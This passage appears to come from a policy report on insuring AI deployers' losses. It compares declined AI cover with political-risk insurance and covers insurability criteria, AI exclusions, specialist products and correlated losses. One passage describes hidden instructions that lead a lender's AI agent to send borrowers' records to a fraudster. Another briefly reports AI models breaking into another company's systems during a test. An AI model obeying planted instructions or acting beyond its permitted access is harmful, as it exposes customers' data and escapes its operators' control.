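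Actual purchases would be better evidence than stated intentions, but low sales of AI policies would not prove overconfidence. CSIS notes that insurers and businesses generally read policies written before generative AI became widespread as covering it. A firm may therefore decline a separate AI policy because it believes it is already insured, rather than because it trusts its AI too much. A large company may also find the limits of specialist policies too low to be worth the trouble.

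High sales of AI cover can also mislead, because customers may acquire it without their managers having thought about AI losses. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines, according to CSIS, so a customer could now get that cover by renewing an ordinary policy.

### Telling overconfidence from a sound refusal

To tell whether a firm declined cover through overconfidence, a researcher would need to know what its managers believed before they decided. The managers would write down their estimates of the chance and likely size of a serious AI loss, and the terms the insurer had offered. An independent tester would estimate the same risk, for example by running the firm's AI agent through thousands of trial cases. The researcher would also need to know the firm's assets, its future profits and which losses its other policies cover.

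Overconfidence explains the lender's refusal if its managers put the chance of the award at 0.5%, the independent tester puts it at 1%, and the managers would have bought the policy had they believed the tester. If they would have refused it even at 1%, their low estimate did not cause the refusal. The tester's estimate may also be wrong, especially for a kind of loss that has never happened.

Waiting for real losses would take too long. Among 1,000 lenders like this one, a 1% annual chance of a large award would produce about ten awards in a year and a 0.5% chance about five, and luck alone can hide that difference. Managers could get quicker results by forecasting how many late fees their agent will wrongly charge next month and checking the forecast against the agent's records. However, a manager who predicts small errors well may still misjudge the risk of a disaster.

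An experiment could separate the explanations more directly. A broker could offer several hundred deployers cover on the same terms, have an independent tester examine all their AI agents, and show a randomly chosen half of the deployers their results before they decide whether to buy. If overconfidence is holding down demand, firms that learn their agent is worse than they thought should buy more often than similar firms that have not seen their results. Firms with too few assets to make insurance worthwhile should still decline. The broker would also have to record any repairs, because a firm that fixes its agent after a bad result may no longer need the cover.

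## What political-risk insurance shows

Companies that invest abroad have long faced a similar decision about insurance. A mining company may spend $500 million on a copper mine, only for a new government to seize it. Political-risk insurance pays for such losses, but in most surveys fewer than half of the companies had bought it. Their purchases before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 offer some evidence on whether companies decline to insure against rare disasters out of overconfidence or for good reasons.

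### What the policies cover

*World Investment and Political Risk* (2011), by MIGA, the World Bank agency that sells this insurance, describes the kinds of loss insurers commonly cover. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of loss | Example | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | A government takes over a foreign company's mine | A series of smaller acts can count if together they amount to a seizure |
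| Political violence | Rebels blow up a power station | The attack usually has to be politically motivated |
| Blocked currency | A subsidiary cannot change its profits into dollars or send them home | The policy does not pay if the local currency merely loses value |
| Breach of contract | A government stops paying for electricity it agreed to buy | The investor usually has to win an arbitration award that the government then fails to pay |

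Insurers generally do not cover changes in a country's laws, such as a new mining tax.

The Norwegian company SN Power had political-risk insurance for its share of a $140 million hydropower plant in Nepal. When the investors bought the insurance from MIGA, widespread violence seemed unlikely, though few other insurers would cover Nepal. In October 2002 insurgents sabotaged the plant's water intake. The damage was small, MIGA paid the claim, and the plant kept running.

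Political losses resemble the AI losses that worry insurers most, because a few can outweigh all the rest. MIGA's figures imply that two losses, from wars in the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, made up roughly half of the claims that members of the Berne Union, the main association of political-risk insurers, had paid since 1990. In 2009 the members paid only $24.2 million in claims, about 3% of their premium income. An insurer that set prices from a few years like 2009 would have charged far too little.

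The reported severity of losses also depends on which companies are surveyed. *The Rising Impact of Political Risk* (Risk Management Magazine, 2018) cites a survey from the same year in which 43% of political losses exceeded $100 million. In an early 2023 survey of a broader group of companies, nearly 70% of reported losses were below $50 million.

Buyers in both markets can also believe they manage the risk well enough themselves. In MIGA's 2010 survey, 95% of investors in developing countries said they actively managed political risk. Most of them preferred methods such as staying on good terms with the local government or taking a local partner, and only 21% used political-risk insurance. A deployer may similarly rely on its own tests and human reviewers.

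### How many companies buy it

The broker Willis, part of WTW, commissions a yearly survey from the research firm Oxford Analytica. The earlier figures below come from Oxford Analytica's *How are leading companies managing today's political risks?* (2019) and *How are global businesses managing today's political risks?* (2023). Another broker, Howden, published a larger survey in *Stepping up* (2025).

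| Survey | Companies asked | Share using political-risk insurance |
|---|---|---|
| MIGA, 2009 | Investors in developing countries | 14% |
| MIGA, 2010 | Investors in developing countries | 21% |
| Oxford Analytica for Willis, probably 2018 | 40 clients | 25% |
| Oxford Analytica for Willis, 2019 | 41 clients | 44% |
| Oxford Analytica for Willis, early 2023 | 50 international companies | 68% |
| Howden, covering 2020 to 2025 | About 500 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | About 38% |

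Oxford Analytica's 2023 report dates the 25% figure to 2019, but the sample of 40 matches the survey published in 2018. The increase to 44% the next year therefore came well before the invasion of Ukraine. That increase, from 10 buyers among 40 companies to 18 among 41, could be partly due to chance. More of the second survey's respondents worked in risk management, so they may have come from companies more inclined to insure.

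Howden's survey is ten times larger than the Willis surveys and found much lower take-up than the 68% Willis found in early 2023. Howden questioned only large companies in the US, the UK and France, while Willis's 2023 sample included smaller companies and every major region. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat 68% as the share of all international companies that insure against political risk.

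Willis, Howden and MIGA all sell or arrange political-risk insurance, so they gain if companies think they need more of it. MIGA at least compared its survey results with actual sales. The share of investors who said they used the insurance rose by half between its two surveys, but insurance sold by Berne Union members stayed at around 10% of foreign direct investment in developing countries in 2009.

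### Why companies refuse it

MIGA also surveyed companies operating in poor or unstable countries prone to conflict. Only 13% had sought political-risk insurance, though one might expect demand to be highest there. The main reasons for going without were that the possible losses were small or that the company could manage the risk itself. Some of these companies may have been overconfident, but for others the decision seems sound, because they had invested little or expected to earn their money back quickly.

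In the 2019 Willis survey, the most common reason companies gave for going without cover was that the insurance did not cover enough of the risks that worried them (33% of answers from 23 companies). Similarly, in MIGA's 2010 survey, investors worried most about governments breaking contracts and changing regulations, but insurers generally do not cover regulatory changes. Companies with this complaint may have understood their risks well and found no policy that suited them.

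In 2020, 47% of companies without political-risk insurance preferred to bear the losses themselves, according to Statista's *Distribution of reasons for companies not using political risk insurance in 2020* (2021). The figure comes from a Willis Towers Watson survey of only a little over 30 companies. If about half of them were uninsured, 47% would be about eight companies. Willis's *2021 Political Risk Survey Report* (2021) warns that respondents were mainly its clients and not typical firms. More than 70% of respondents worked for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, many of which could probably absorb a moderate loss, as BP did.

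Howden's survey results look more like evidence of ignorance. Of the companies surveyed, 51% had suffered a political loss on a foreign investment since 2020. Among those that had not bought cover, 73% named a lack of understanding as a barrier, 54% saw no need for the insurance and 48% did not know it existed. Executives could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

Howden suggests that companies often see no need for cover because they know too little about it. That may be true of some, but a company with factories only in Canada and Germany could understand the insurance fully and still see no need for it. Not knowing about a policy is also different from underestimating the risk. An executive may fear expropriation without knowing that insurance against it exists, and a broker could explain the insurance without changing the executive's view of the danger.

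Among companies that had bought cover, 58% said it was expensive for their budget and 55% said claiming was difficult. A company that hears about these problems may reasonably decide the policy is worth less than its limit suggests.

### Buying after the invasion

Sam Wilkin, director of political-risk analysis at Willis, thinks companies were too complacent before the war in Ukraine. In 2020 only 30% of those surveyed were concerned about political violence, and three years later 50% reported losing money to it (Wilkin, 2024, *Political Risk Survey Report 2024*). In early 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, companies still worried more about political risk in Asia than in Europe.

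Oxford Analytica's 2023 report partly defends that ranking on the grounds that companies usually have far more money at stake in China than in Russia. Before the war, US companies had invested about four times as much in Barbados as in Russia. A company with $2 billion of assets in China and $20 million in Russia had good reason to worry more about China, even if it correctly guessed that war in Europe was more likely.

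MIGA's survey also offers some evidence that companies do not ignore rare disasters. Only 6% of investors had lost money to expropriation in the previous three years, but twice as many thought the risk was high, perhaps because an expropriation often destroys the whole investment.

Companies seem to buy more insurance after a loss. In the 2019 Willis survey, 54% of companies that had suffered a political loss had insurance, compared with 23% of the others. This fits the experiments in which people bought insurance only after suffering a loss. However, the group without losses contained only 13 companies, three of them insured, and three more buyers would have removed most of the gap. Companies with many projects in unstable countries are also more likely both to suffer losses and to need insurance, whatever their managers believe.

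Even a company that estimated its risk correctly might refuse cover before a war and buy it afterwards. In 2009 the average premium was about 0.7% of the amount insured, according to MIGA. At that rate, insuring a $50 million factory would cost $350,000 a year. If the yearly chance of losing the factory is 0.3%, the expected loss is $150,000, so a company that can bear the loss may sensibly decline. If a war raises the chance to 1%, the expected loss becomes $500,000, and the policy is a bargain if the insurer hasn't raised its price.

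The invasion gave everyone new information about Russia and made some investments more dangerous, for instance because governments imposed sanctions. A company that bought political-risk insurance afterward had therefore not necessarily been overconfident before the war.

The rise to 68% is harder still to interpret because Willis changed whom it surveyed. Through 2022, it surveyed only clients of WTW and Oxford Analytica, and nearly 70% of those in the 2022 survey had revenue above $10 billion. In 2023 it chose a more representative group. This change could have moved the figure in either direction. The earlier clients invested heavily in managing political risk, so replacing them might have lowered the share with insurance. But very large companies can more easily bear their own losses, so including smaller ones might have raised it, although MIGA found that small companies were less likely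 to insure than medium-sized and large ones.

Other answers suggest that the war did affect demand. In the 2023 survey, 54% of companies said they had added insurance or other financial protection since the fighting escalated. An executive at an Asian conglomerate said Russia's invasion had stranded dozens of the company's aircraft, and that it had bought more political-risk insurance in response. These answers do not require comparing different samples, but they are companies' own reports to a survey firm working for a broker.

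Wilkin thinks companies' answers to a 2023 survey may have been an overreaction. Nearly half predicted that deglobalisation would "greatly strengthen" in the coming year, up from 16% the year before. By 2024, the share predicting this was about 15% or lower for most geopolitical trends. If Wilkin is right, a company that bought insurance in 2023 may have gone from underestimating its risk to overestimating it.

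### Does the insurance reduce losses?

Howden reports that insured companies' largest losses were $1.4 million lower on average than those of uninsured companies. These losses were counted before insurance payouts, so the payouts do not explain the difference. Insurance might have reduced the losses by deterring governments, which may hesitate to seize a project insured by the World Bank or a powerful state. But Howden did not compare otherwise similar investments, so the difference may have other causes.

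Suppose one company invests $100 million in a country at war and can't find an insurer, while another invests $20 million in a stable country and insures the investment. The second will probably report smaller losses even if its policy has no effect on them. Insurers may also turn away risky projects, and cautious companies may both buy insurance and choose safer partners. Howden found that larger investments tended to suffer larger losses.

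The average also hides large differences between causes of loss. Howden compared seven causes, and insured companies had the larger losses for three of them. The $1.4 million is a simple average across the seven, so a cause that affected 15% of companies counts as much as one that affected 40%. A better test would compare insured and uninsured projects of similar size, in the same industry and country, before and after the same political shock.

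### Cover that fails in a crisis

A company that waits for a crisis to buy political-risk insurance may find insurers reluctant to sell it. Before 2022, Willis's brokers mainly had to persuade clients that political risk mattered. By the summer of 2022, according to Reinsurance News, clients understood the danger, and the brokers' main difficulty was persuading insurers to cover it. WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) describes insurers as more flexible about multi-country policies that exclude high-risk areas, where a company may most want protection.

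A company that already has a policy can also lose it. In March 2026, during the war in the Middle East, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Marine war policies commonly allow insurers to cancel at a few days' notice and offer new terms, so a shipowner who had paid premiums through years of peace could face a much higher price, or get no offer at all, just as the danger became serious.

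MIGA describes longer-term insurance for foreign investments as non-cancellable, so an insurer cannot drop a factory because a war has started nearby. New buyers still pay more. Willis forecast in *Geopolitical instability, digital infrastructure are reshaping global insurance markets* (May 2026) that political-risk prices in Gulf countries would rise by as much as 20% to 30%. Allianz Commercial, which sells cover against political violence, reported in *War becomes the number one political violence risk* (2026) that the fighting had increased demand for it.

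Many companies that had leased aircraft to Russian airlines could not get them back after Russia invaded Ukraine. Many had "all-risks" cover, which pays for most kinds of physical loss, and separate war-risk cover with a lower limit. In aviation, war risks usually include seizure by a government, even where there is no fighting. In 2025, more than three years after the invasion, the High Court in London decided that the loss fell under the war-risk cover.

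For an owner with $500 million of aircraft in Russia, a $500 million all-risks limit and a $200 million war-risk limit, such a ruling would cap the payout at $200 million. The owner would have rightly feared a large loss and bought insurance, but would still bear at least $300 million of it. A deployer could face a similar dispute if its AI agent leaked customer records and its cyber policy had a much lower limit than its professional liability policy.

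### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Political-risk insurance mainly protects a company's own property and income. If an uninsured mining company loses its mine, its owners and creditors bear the cost. A judgment-proof deployer leaves part of the cost to the people it harms, so its refusal to insure matters to society in a way that the mining company's usually does not.

Governments also provide much of the insurance. In mid-2010, public insurers held about two-thirds of the Berne Union's portfolio. Some public insurers can put pressure on the government that caused a loss, and the member states of the African Trade Insurance Agency must by law reimburse it for most of the claims it pays. The liability cap in a model provider's contract would usually limit how much an AI insurer could recover from the provider.

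Large policies are easier to find for political risks than for AI risks. In July 2010, private insurers could together cover up to $1.2 billion for a single project, many times the combined limits of the Armilla and AIUC policies. Companies that decline political-risk insurance are therefore more likely than large AI deployers to have had a real choice. Political-risk insurers can also limit how much they cover in any one country, but a fault in one AI model may affect deployers in many countries.

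Before deciding whether to insure, an AI deployer can test its agent to see whether some of its confidence is justified. It can also restrict what the agent is allowed to do. A mining company cannot run trials of a change of government, and it cannot move a mine once it has built it.

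## Which AI losses are insurable, and which are covered now

A deployer can buy more cover only if insurers can bear the loss and are willing to insure it. Insurers often exclude losses they could bear. Policies that do not mention AI may also require insurers to pay for AI losses they never priced.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The table applies them to two cases. In the first, one firm's chatbot gives a customer false information, as Air Canada's did. In the second, a fault appears in a model that thousands of firms use, for example because an update makes it misread contracts.

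| Criterion | What insurers need | One chatbot's false statement | A fault in a widely used model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by accident | Met, if the firm did not intend the error | Met, since deployers do not control when the model fails |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Usually met, though a chatbot can repeat an error to many customers | Not met, because the total grows with the number of users |
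| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Probably met (Air Canada owed CAD 812) | Unknown |
| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate | Partly met: tests show how often the chatbot errs, but not how often customers sue | Barely met: providers publish reports on past failures, but there are few |
| Information | The buyer knows little that the insurer does not | Partly met: the firm knows more about its own checks | Partly met: neither the deployer nor the insurer can inspect the provider's model fully |
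| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | Probably met: several insurers sell this cover | Not met: a premium that allowed for the worst case would cost more than deployers would pay |
| Limits | They are high enough to be useful | Met for most claims | Doubtful: useful limits for thousands of firms may add up to more than the insurer can pay |
| Public policy | Cover does not reward wrongdoing | Met for honest mistakes | Met |
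| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and makes liability reasonably clear | Mostly met, where courts reason as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case | Doubtful: courts would have to divide the blame between provider and deployers |

Alex Leung and colleagues, in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense Berliner's list to six criteria and reach similar results. They judge that hallucinations (an AI system's false statements) meet all six. Losses from the failure of a widely used model violate three: they are not independent, their total has no ceiling, and an adequate premium would be unaffordable.

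They judge the insurability of hallucinations somewhat generously. They count the maximum loss as bounded partly because policies have limits, but the deployer still owes any damages above the limit. They also infer from several insurers' quotes that hallucinations can be priced. The quotes show that those insurers are willing to try, but the premiums may prove too low.

The two cases can also occur together. If 3,000 retailers build chatbots on the same model and an update makes it invent refund rights, each retailer faces small claims like Moffatt's, but an insurer that covers all 3,000 faces one large event.

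The lender's possible $100 million award falls between the two cases. It is far larger than a single customer's claim, but the fault may lie in how this lender set up its agent, so other firms would not necessarily share it. An insurer could cover such a loss up to a limit it can afford.

### The Geneva Association's verdicts

The Geneva Association (2025) applied nine Berliner criteria for insurability to generative AI as a whole. Its research summary lists three violations under traditional insurance models: excessive maximum losses, large average losses, and information asymmetry, meaning the insurer cannot see what the buyer knows.

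CSIS lists the same three in one passage of its paper, but in another it replaces average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association is less worried about frequency. It says data are scarce now but expects enough losses to make estimates possible in the medium term. If frequency were the main obstacle, insurers could wait for more claims, but waiting does not make a very large loss smaller.

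The association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate, and it thinks insurers can cover generative AI risks with specialised products and better methods of assessment. Its ratings are harsher than those of Leung and colleagues partly because it rates a chatbot's wrong answer together with deepfake fraud, copyright claims and faulty medical diagnoses.

The association considers older AI systems that only classify or predict, such as a model that flags suspicious card payments, relatively insurable because they do a narrow task and their errors are easier to measure. A deployer that uses both older and newer systems may therefore find the older ones easy to insure and the newer ones hard.

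### Uninsurable and excluded losses

An exclusion shows only that an insurer does not want to cover a loss under a particular policy. General liability policies, for example, ordinarily exclude car accidents, which are among the most insurable losses, and firms cover them with motor insurance instead. Leung and colleagues make the same point about AI, noting that some insurers cover many of the losses that others exclude, including hallucinations.

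Some losses are hard to insure under any policy. Liability insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so a company that knowingly exaggerates what its AI can do should not expect its D&O policy to pay. Leung and colleagues think AI has not changed this limit.

They also discuss what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An AI agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out. The lender's agent might do all three. A fraudster could hide instructions in a message to the agent, which might then send the fraudster other borrowers' records. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, so Leung and colleagues recommend changing the system before looking for insurance.

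They consider the failure of a widely used model the only new insurability problem. They found no product that covers an insurer's combined losses from such a failure, though a single deployer's policy might still pay for that deployer's share of the losses.

### Policies that do not mention AI

A policy provides silent cover if it may pay for an AI loss without mentioning AI. Suppose a hospital's general liability policy covers injuries to visitors, and an AI-guided cleaning robot runs over a visitor's foot. If the policy contains no AI exclusion, the insurer cannot refuse the claim merely because AI was involved. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, explains silent cover this way in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

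Silent cover is uncertain because the policy's other conditions still apply. Cyber policies often require "unauthorized access" to a computer system. If a fraudster tricks the lender's agent into sending out records it had permission to read, the lender and its insurer could disagree about whether anyone gained unauthorized access.

Silent cover may still be most of the existing cover. According to CSIS, AIUC estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from unpriced silent cover. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if firms and insurers want more explicit cover.

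### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses. For example, the Chinese state insurer PICC is testing a policy for companies that offer generative AI services. According to the Geneva Association, the policy pays if, through negligence or error, the service's output infringes someone's copyright or portrait rights or damages their reputation, and that person files a formal claim during the policy period.

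Naming the losses in a policy makes the cover clearer but can also narrow it. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that an endorsement (an amendment to a policy) may protect the buyer only in the situations it lists. A firm with PICC's policy would know it was covered for a copyright claim, but would need another policy to cover dangerous medical advice from its chatbot.

### The standard exclusions

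Many US insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Insurers asked Verisk for a way to exclude generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Since January 2026, they have been able to choose among three endorsements that do so.

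| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold and work finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

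Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. If a shop's AI-written newsletter falsely accused a rival of fraud, either of the first two endorsements would remove the shop's cover for the rival's lawsuit.

The ISO endorsements would make little difference to Air Canada or the lender. A customer who misses a refund or pays a wrongful late fee loses only money, and general liability policies do not ordinarily cover purely financial losses. The lender would seek coverage under its professional liability policy, which the endorsements do not change.

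The endorsements exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses (full wording in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Both phrases are open to dispute.

Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to draft a safety plan, the plan omits an inspection, and a scaffold with a missing bolt collapses. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the AI exclusion may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. But Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) points out that courts are supposed to read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. The law firm advises policyholders, so it has reason to stress that rule. The builder has no cover for the collapse if a court reads the exclusion broadly, but may still be covered under a narrow reading because the missing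 bolt was also a cause.

The definition raises a similar difficulty. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a factory camera system that passes a whole batch of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. The system's only output is a decision to pass or reject each item, not text or pictures. The manufacturer's cover could depend on whether that decision counts as a "response".

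### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for D&O and E&O policies. According to CSIS, it removes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. An insurer could therefore invoke the exclusion even if a plaintiff only alleged that the firm had used AI.

Berkley's definition also covers much more than generative AI. Jones Day quotes it as including machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Reuters (2025) notes that even a statistical model might qualify, in which case the exclusion could apply to the lender's credit-scoring formula as well as its new agent.

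Fenwick argues that cover often depends on how a plaintiff describes the claim, so plaintiffs may be able to influence whether such exclusions apply. A borrower who wants the lender's insurer to pay has a reason to allege careless accounting and not mention AI. That would not help if the insurer could show that the lender's AI agent had set the fees.

### Filed, approved and in force

Before an AI exclusion affects a US firm, ISO or an insurer usually drafts the wording, the insurer files it with state regulators, and the regulators approve it where approval is needed. The insurer then has to attach it to the firm's policy, usually at renewal. The published counts cover only filings and approvals.

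More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. This is a share of requests, so it does not measure how many insurers exclude AI or how many firms have lost cover. One insurance group can file many requests through its subsidiaries, and it may never use the approved wording.

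The insurer AIG, for instance, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Jergler he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought its extent might remain unclear until more policies came up for renewal.

Some insurers appear to have gone further. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions, but it gives no count, so this could mean a few insurers or most of them. CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

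### Two maps of coverage

Two attempts to map AI cover seem to contradict each other, mainly because they count different things. Leung and colleagues found that 52.7% of insurers' public positions on AI threats claimed that the threat was covered. CSIS counted 90 of 112 cells (80%) marked as excluded in the Geneva Association's table.

| | Leung and colleagues | Geneva Association |
|---|---|---|
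| Rows | 55 threats, such as hallucinations or a hijacked agent | 14 kinds of loss, such as bodily injury or defamation |
| Columns | 14 AI products, 6 ordinary types of policy and 6 exclusions | 8 ordinary types of policy |
| Source | Mostly insurers' public materials, up to May 2026 | A 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, which the association adapted |
| Cells showing cover | 243 | 13 available and 9 limited |
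| Cells showing possible silent cover | 127 | No such category |
| Cells showing exclusion | 91 | 90 |
| Cells showing no position | 969 | None |

The 52.7% leaves out the 969 cells with no public position. Including them would lower the share with claimed cover to 17%. More than half of Leung and colleagues' columns are products they included because insurers market them as AI cover. Four of these products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 cells with claimed cover.

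Leung and colleagues also judged coverage from insurers' marketing rather than the policies themselves. If an insurer's website said its product covers hallucinations, they counted hallucinations as covered. They acknowledge that the contracts would show less coverage, and call their figure an upper bound.

Their treatment of exclusions has the opposite effect. They recorded the ISO endorsements as excluding only three threats, although a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. Berkley's exclusion accounts for 39. The count also doesn't reflect how many firms hold each policy, so a specialist product with a few dozen customers can fill more cells than an endorsement that thousands of firms receive.

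The Geneva Association's 80% is also misleading because a table of losses against policies can show mostly gaps even when every loss is covered. A family with motor, home, health and life insurance has cover for a car crash, a house fire, an illness and a death. But if each policy covers only one of those losses, 12 of the 16 cells in a table of the four losses against the four policies would show no cover.

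Firms' policies divide losses in a similar way. A D&O policy isn't meant to pay for a broken leg, so excluding bodily injury from it leaves no gap if the firm's general liability policy covers the injury. The table has 13 available cells for 14 kinds of loss. Some losses have cover under two types of policy and others under none, but the table isn't evidence that firms lack cover for 80% of AI losses.

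The gaps in the table are mostly the ordinary boundaries between policies, along with some losses that firms already had trouble insuring. CSIS presents the table as showing insurers' retreat from AI, but Aon's original analysis dates from 2023, more than two years before the ISO endorsements took effect.

Neither map weights threats by how often they cause harm. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, that compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products purportedly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three purportedly covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may cause more losses than this suggests, because a gradual decline is less likely to make the news than a $25 million theft.

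### What deployers can buy

The main AI insurance products cover quite different losses. The descriptions below come from Leung and colleagues, CSIS and the Geneva Association, and the actual policies may cover less.

| Product | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI liability | Claims over an AI system's errors, including hallucinations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC AI liability | Failures of AI agents, including hallucinations and data leaks | Up to $50 million, with an audit |
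| Testudo AI liability | Lawsuits over the use of generative AI by medium-sized and large companies | Only claims that arrive during the policy period |
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performing worse than an agreed standard | A separate limit for each guarantee |
| AXA XL cyber endorsement | Corrupted training data, use of data without the necessary rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | May not apply to firms that use another company's AI service |
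| Coalition deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Money sent to a fraudster may need crime cover |

Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, differs from ordinary liability insurance because it backs a supplier's performance guarantee. Suppose the lender's supplier guarantees that its agent will calculate at least 99% of late fees correctly. If the agent gets only 97% right, the supplier owes the lender the promised compensation, and Munich Re covers it without anyone having to sue. The compensation might still be far less than the lender would owe its borrowers.

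AXA XL's endorsement is a poor fit for most deployers because they use other companies' models. CSIS suggests that insurers find it easier to cover firms that control their own models because those firms can show how they trained and tested them. A deployer usually cannot provide that evidence about its provider's model.

The largest limits, $25 million to $50 million, would be more than enough for a business whose worst AI loss is a few million dollars, but the Geneva Association warns that low limits may leave businesses that rely heavily on AI underinsured. A few very large buyers can get more. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is still much less than the claims it faces.

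Some AI insurance policies are "surplus-lines" policies, which US insurers sell outside the ordinary state licensing system. Leung and colleagues note that this affects a buyer's protection if the insurer fails. Two policies with the same $25 million limit may therefore not be equally safe.

### Losing cover at renewal

A firm can renew the same type of policy with the same insurer every year and still lose its AI cover. The ISO endorsements carry a warning in capital letters that they change the policy, but Fenwick describes less visible changes, such as a narrower definition or a revised standard form, that a firm may not notice until it makes a claim.

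For example, a cyber policy that covers harm by "users" may not cover what an AI agent does if it defines users as employees and contractors. Such a policy could leave a firm like PocketOS without cover even without an AI exclusion. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, security chiefs were advised to check how their policies define "user", according to CSIS.

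An AI exclusion added at renewal can also remove cover for mistakes a firm has already made. Professional liability and D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose the lender's agent overcharges borrowers throughout 2026, the lender renews in January 2027 with an AI exclusion, and the borrowers sue in March. The 2027 policy excludes the claim, and the 2026 policy does not cover it because nobody sued or notified the insurer in time. General liability policies more often cover injuries that happen during the policy year, whenever the claim is made, so a new exclusion usually leaves past injuries covered.

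Many firms may be at risk of losing AI cover without noticing. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2026), more than 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI risks. The association ran the survey in early 2025, before the ISO endorsements took effect, so many of these firms may have been right. A firm that later renewed with an exclusion would be underinsured by mistake if it still believed it was covered, or because of the market if it noticed the exclusion but could not find replacement cover.

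### The case for exclusions

Insurers can reasonably object to paying for a risk they never charged for. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. PropertyCasualty360 says the ISO endorsements clarify that general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind. It also says adding them will generally reduce cover. Policyholders can fairly reply that a policy's wording determines what it covers, whatever the insurer intended.

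Unpriced cover also shifts costs between firms. Suppose 1,000 firms pay the same premium, and 100 of them run AI agents, which add $50,000 per firm to the insurer's expected claims each year. If the insurer raises every premium equally to recover the $5 million, each firm pays $5,000 more. The firms with agents then pay only a tenth of the cost they add, which gives them less reason to make their agents safer, and the 900 firms without agents pay the rest. Excluding AI from the ordinary policy and selling AI cover separately would correct both problems.

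Lam argues that exclusions can keep customers insured, because an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. A hospital would be better off with a general liability policy that excludes generative AI than with no policy.

This argument is weaker if firms cannot buy back what the exclusion removes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create confusion and noted that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance, which may influence its view, but if claims are few, silent cover has so far cost insurers little. That could change, because one widespread failure could cost them more than many years with few claims.

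Broad exclusions can also remove cover for risks that insurers have priced for decades. If an accountant misses a client's tax deadline and an AI assistant drafts the apology, the missed deadline is ordinary negligence, but the insurer might still refuse to pay under wording as broad as Berkley's. Jones Day suggests that policyholders negotiate exceptions for incidental AI use. Such an exception would keep the accountant covered while letting the insurer charge separately for an AI system that prepares tax returns itself.

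## Correlated losses and tail losses

Insurers can cope with one very large loss more easily than with thousands of smaller ones that share a cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the broker Aon, thinks insurers could pay for one loss of $400 million, but not for a mistake by an AI provider that produced 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once.

Whether that is right depends on the size of the claims. At $1 million each, 10,000 claims would total $10 billion, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions, with some strain. At $400 million each, 1,000 claims would total $400 billion, more than half the capital of the world's reinsurers, which Aon estimated at $735 billion in June 2025. But correlation makes insurance expensive even when potential losses are far smaller than the industry's capital.

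### How correlation stops pooling from working

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies. Each policyholder has a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year and otherwise loses nothing, so the insurer expects ten losses, or $100 million of claims. How far its actual claims stray from $100 million depends on whether the losses tend to occur together.

The standard deviation measures this spread. It is roughly the typical distance from the average. When *n* policies carry the same risk, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is

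σ√((1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ).

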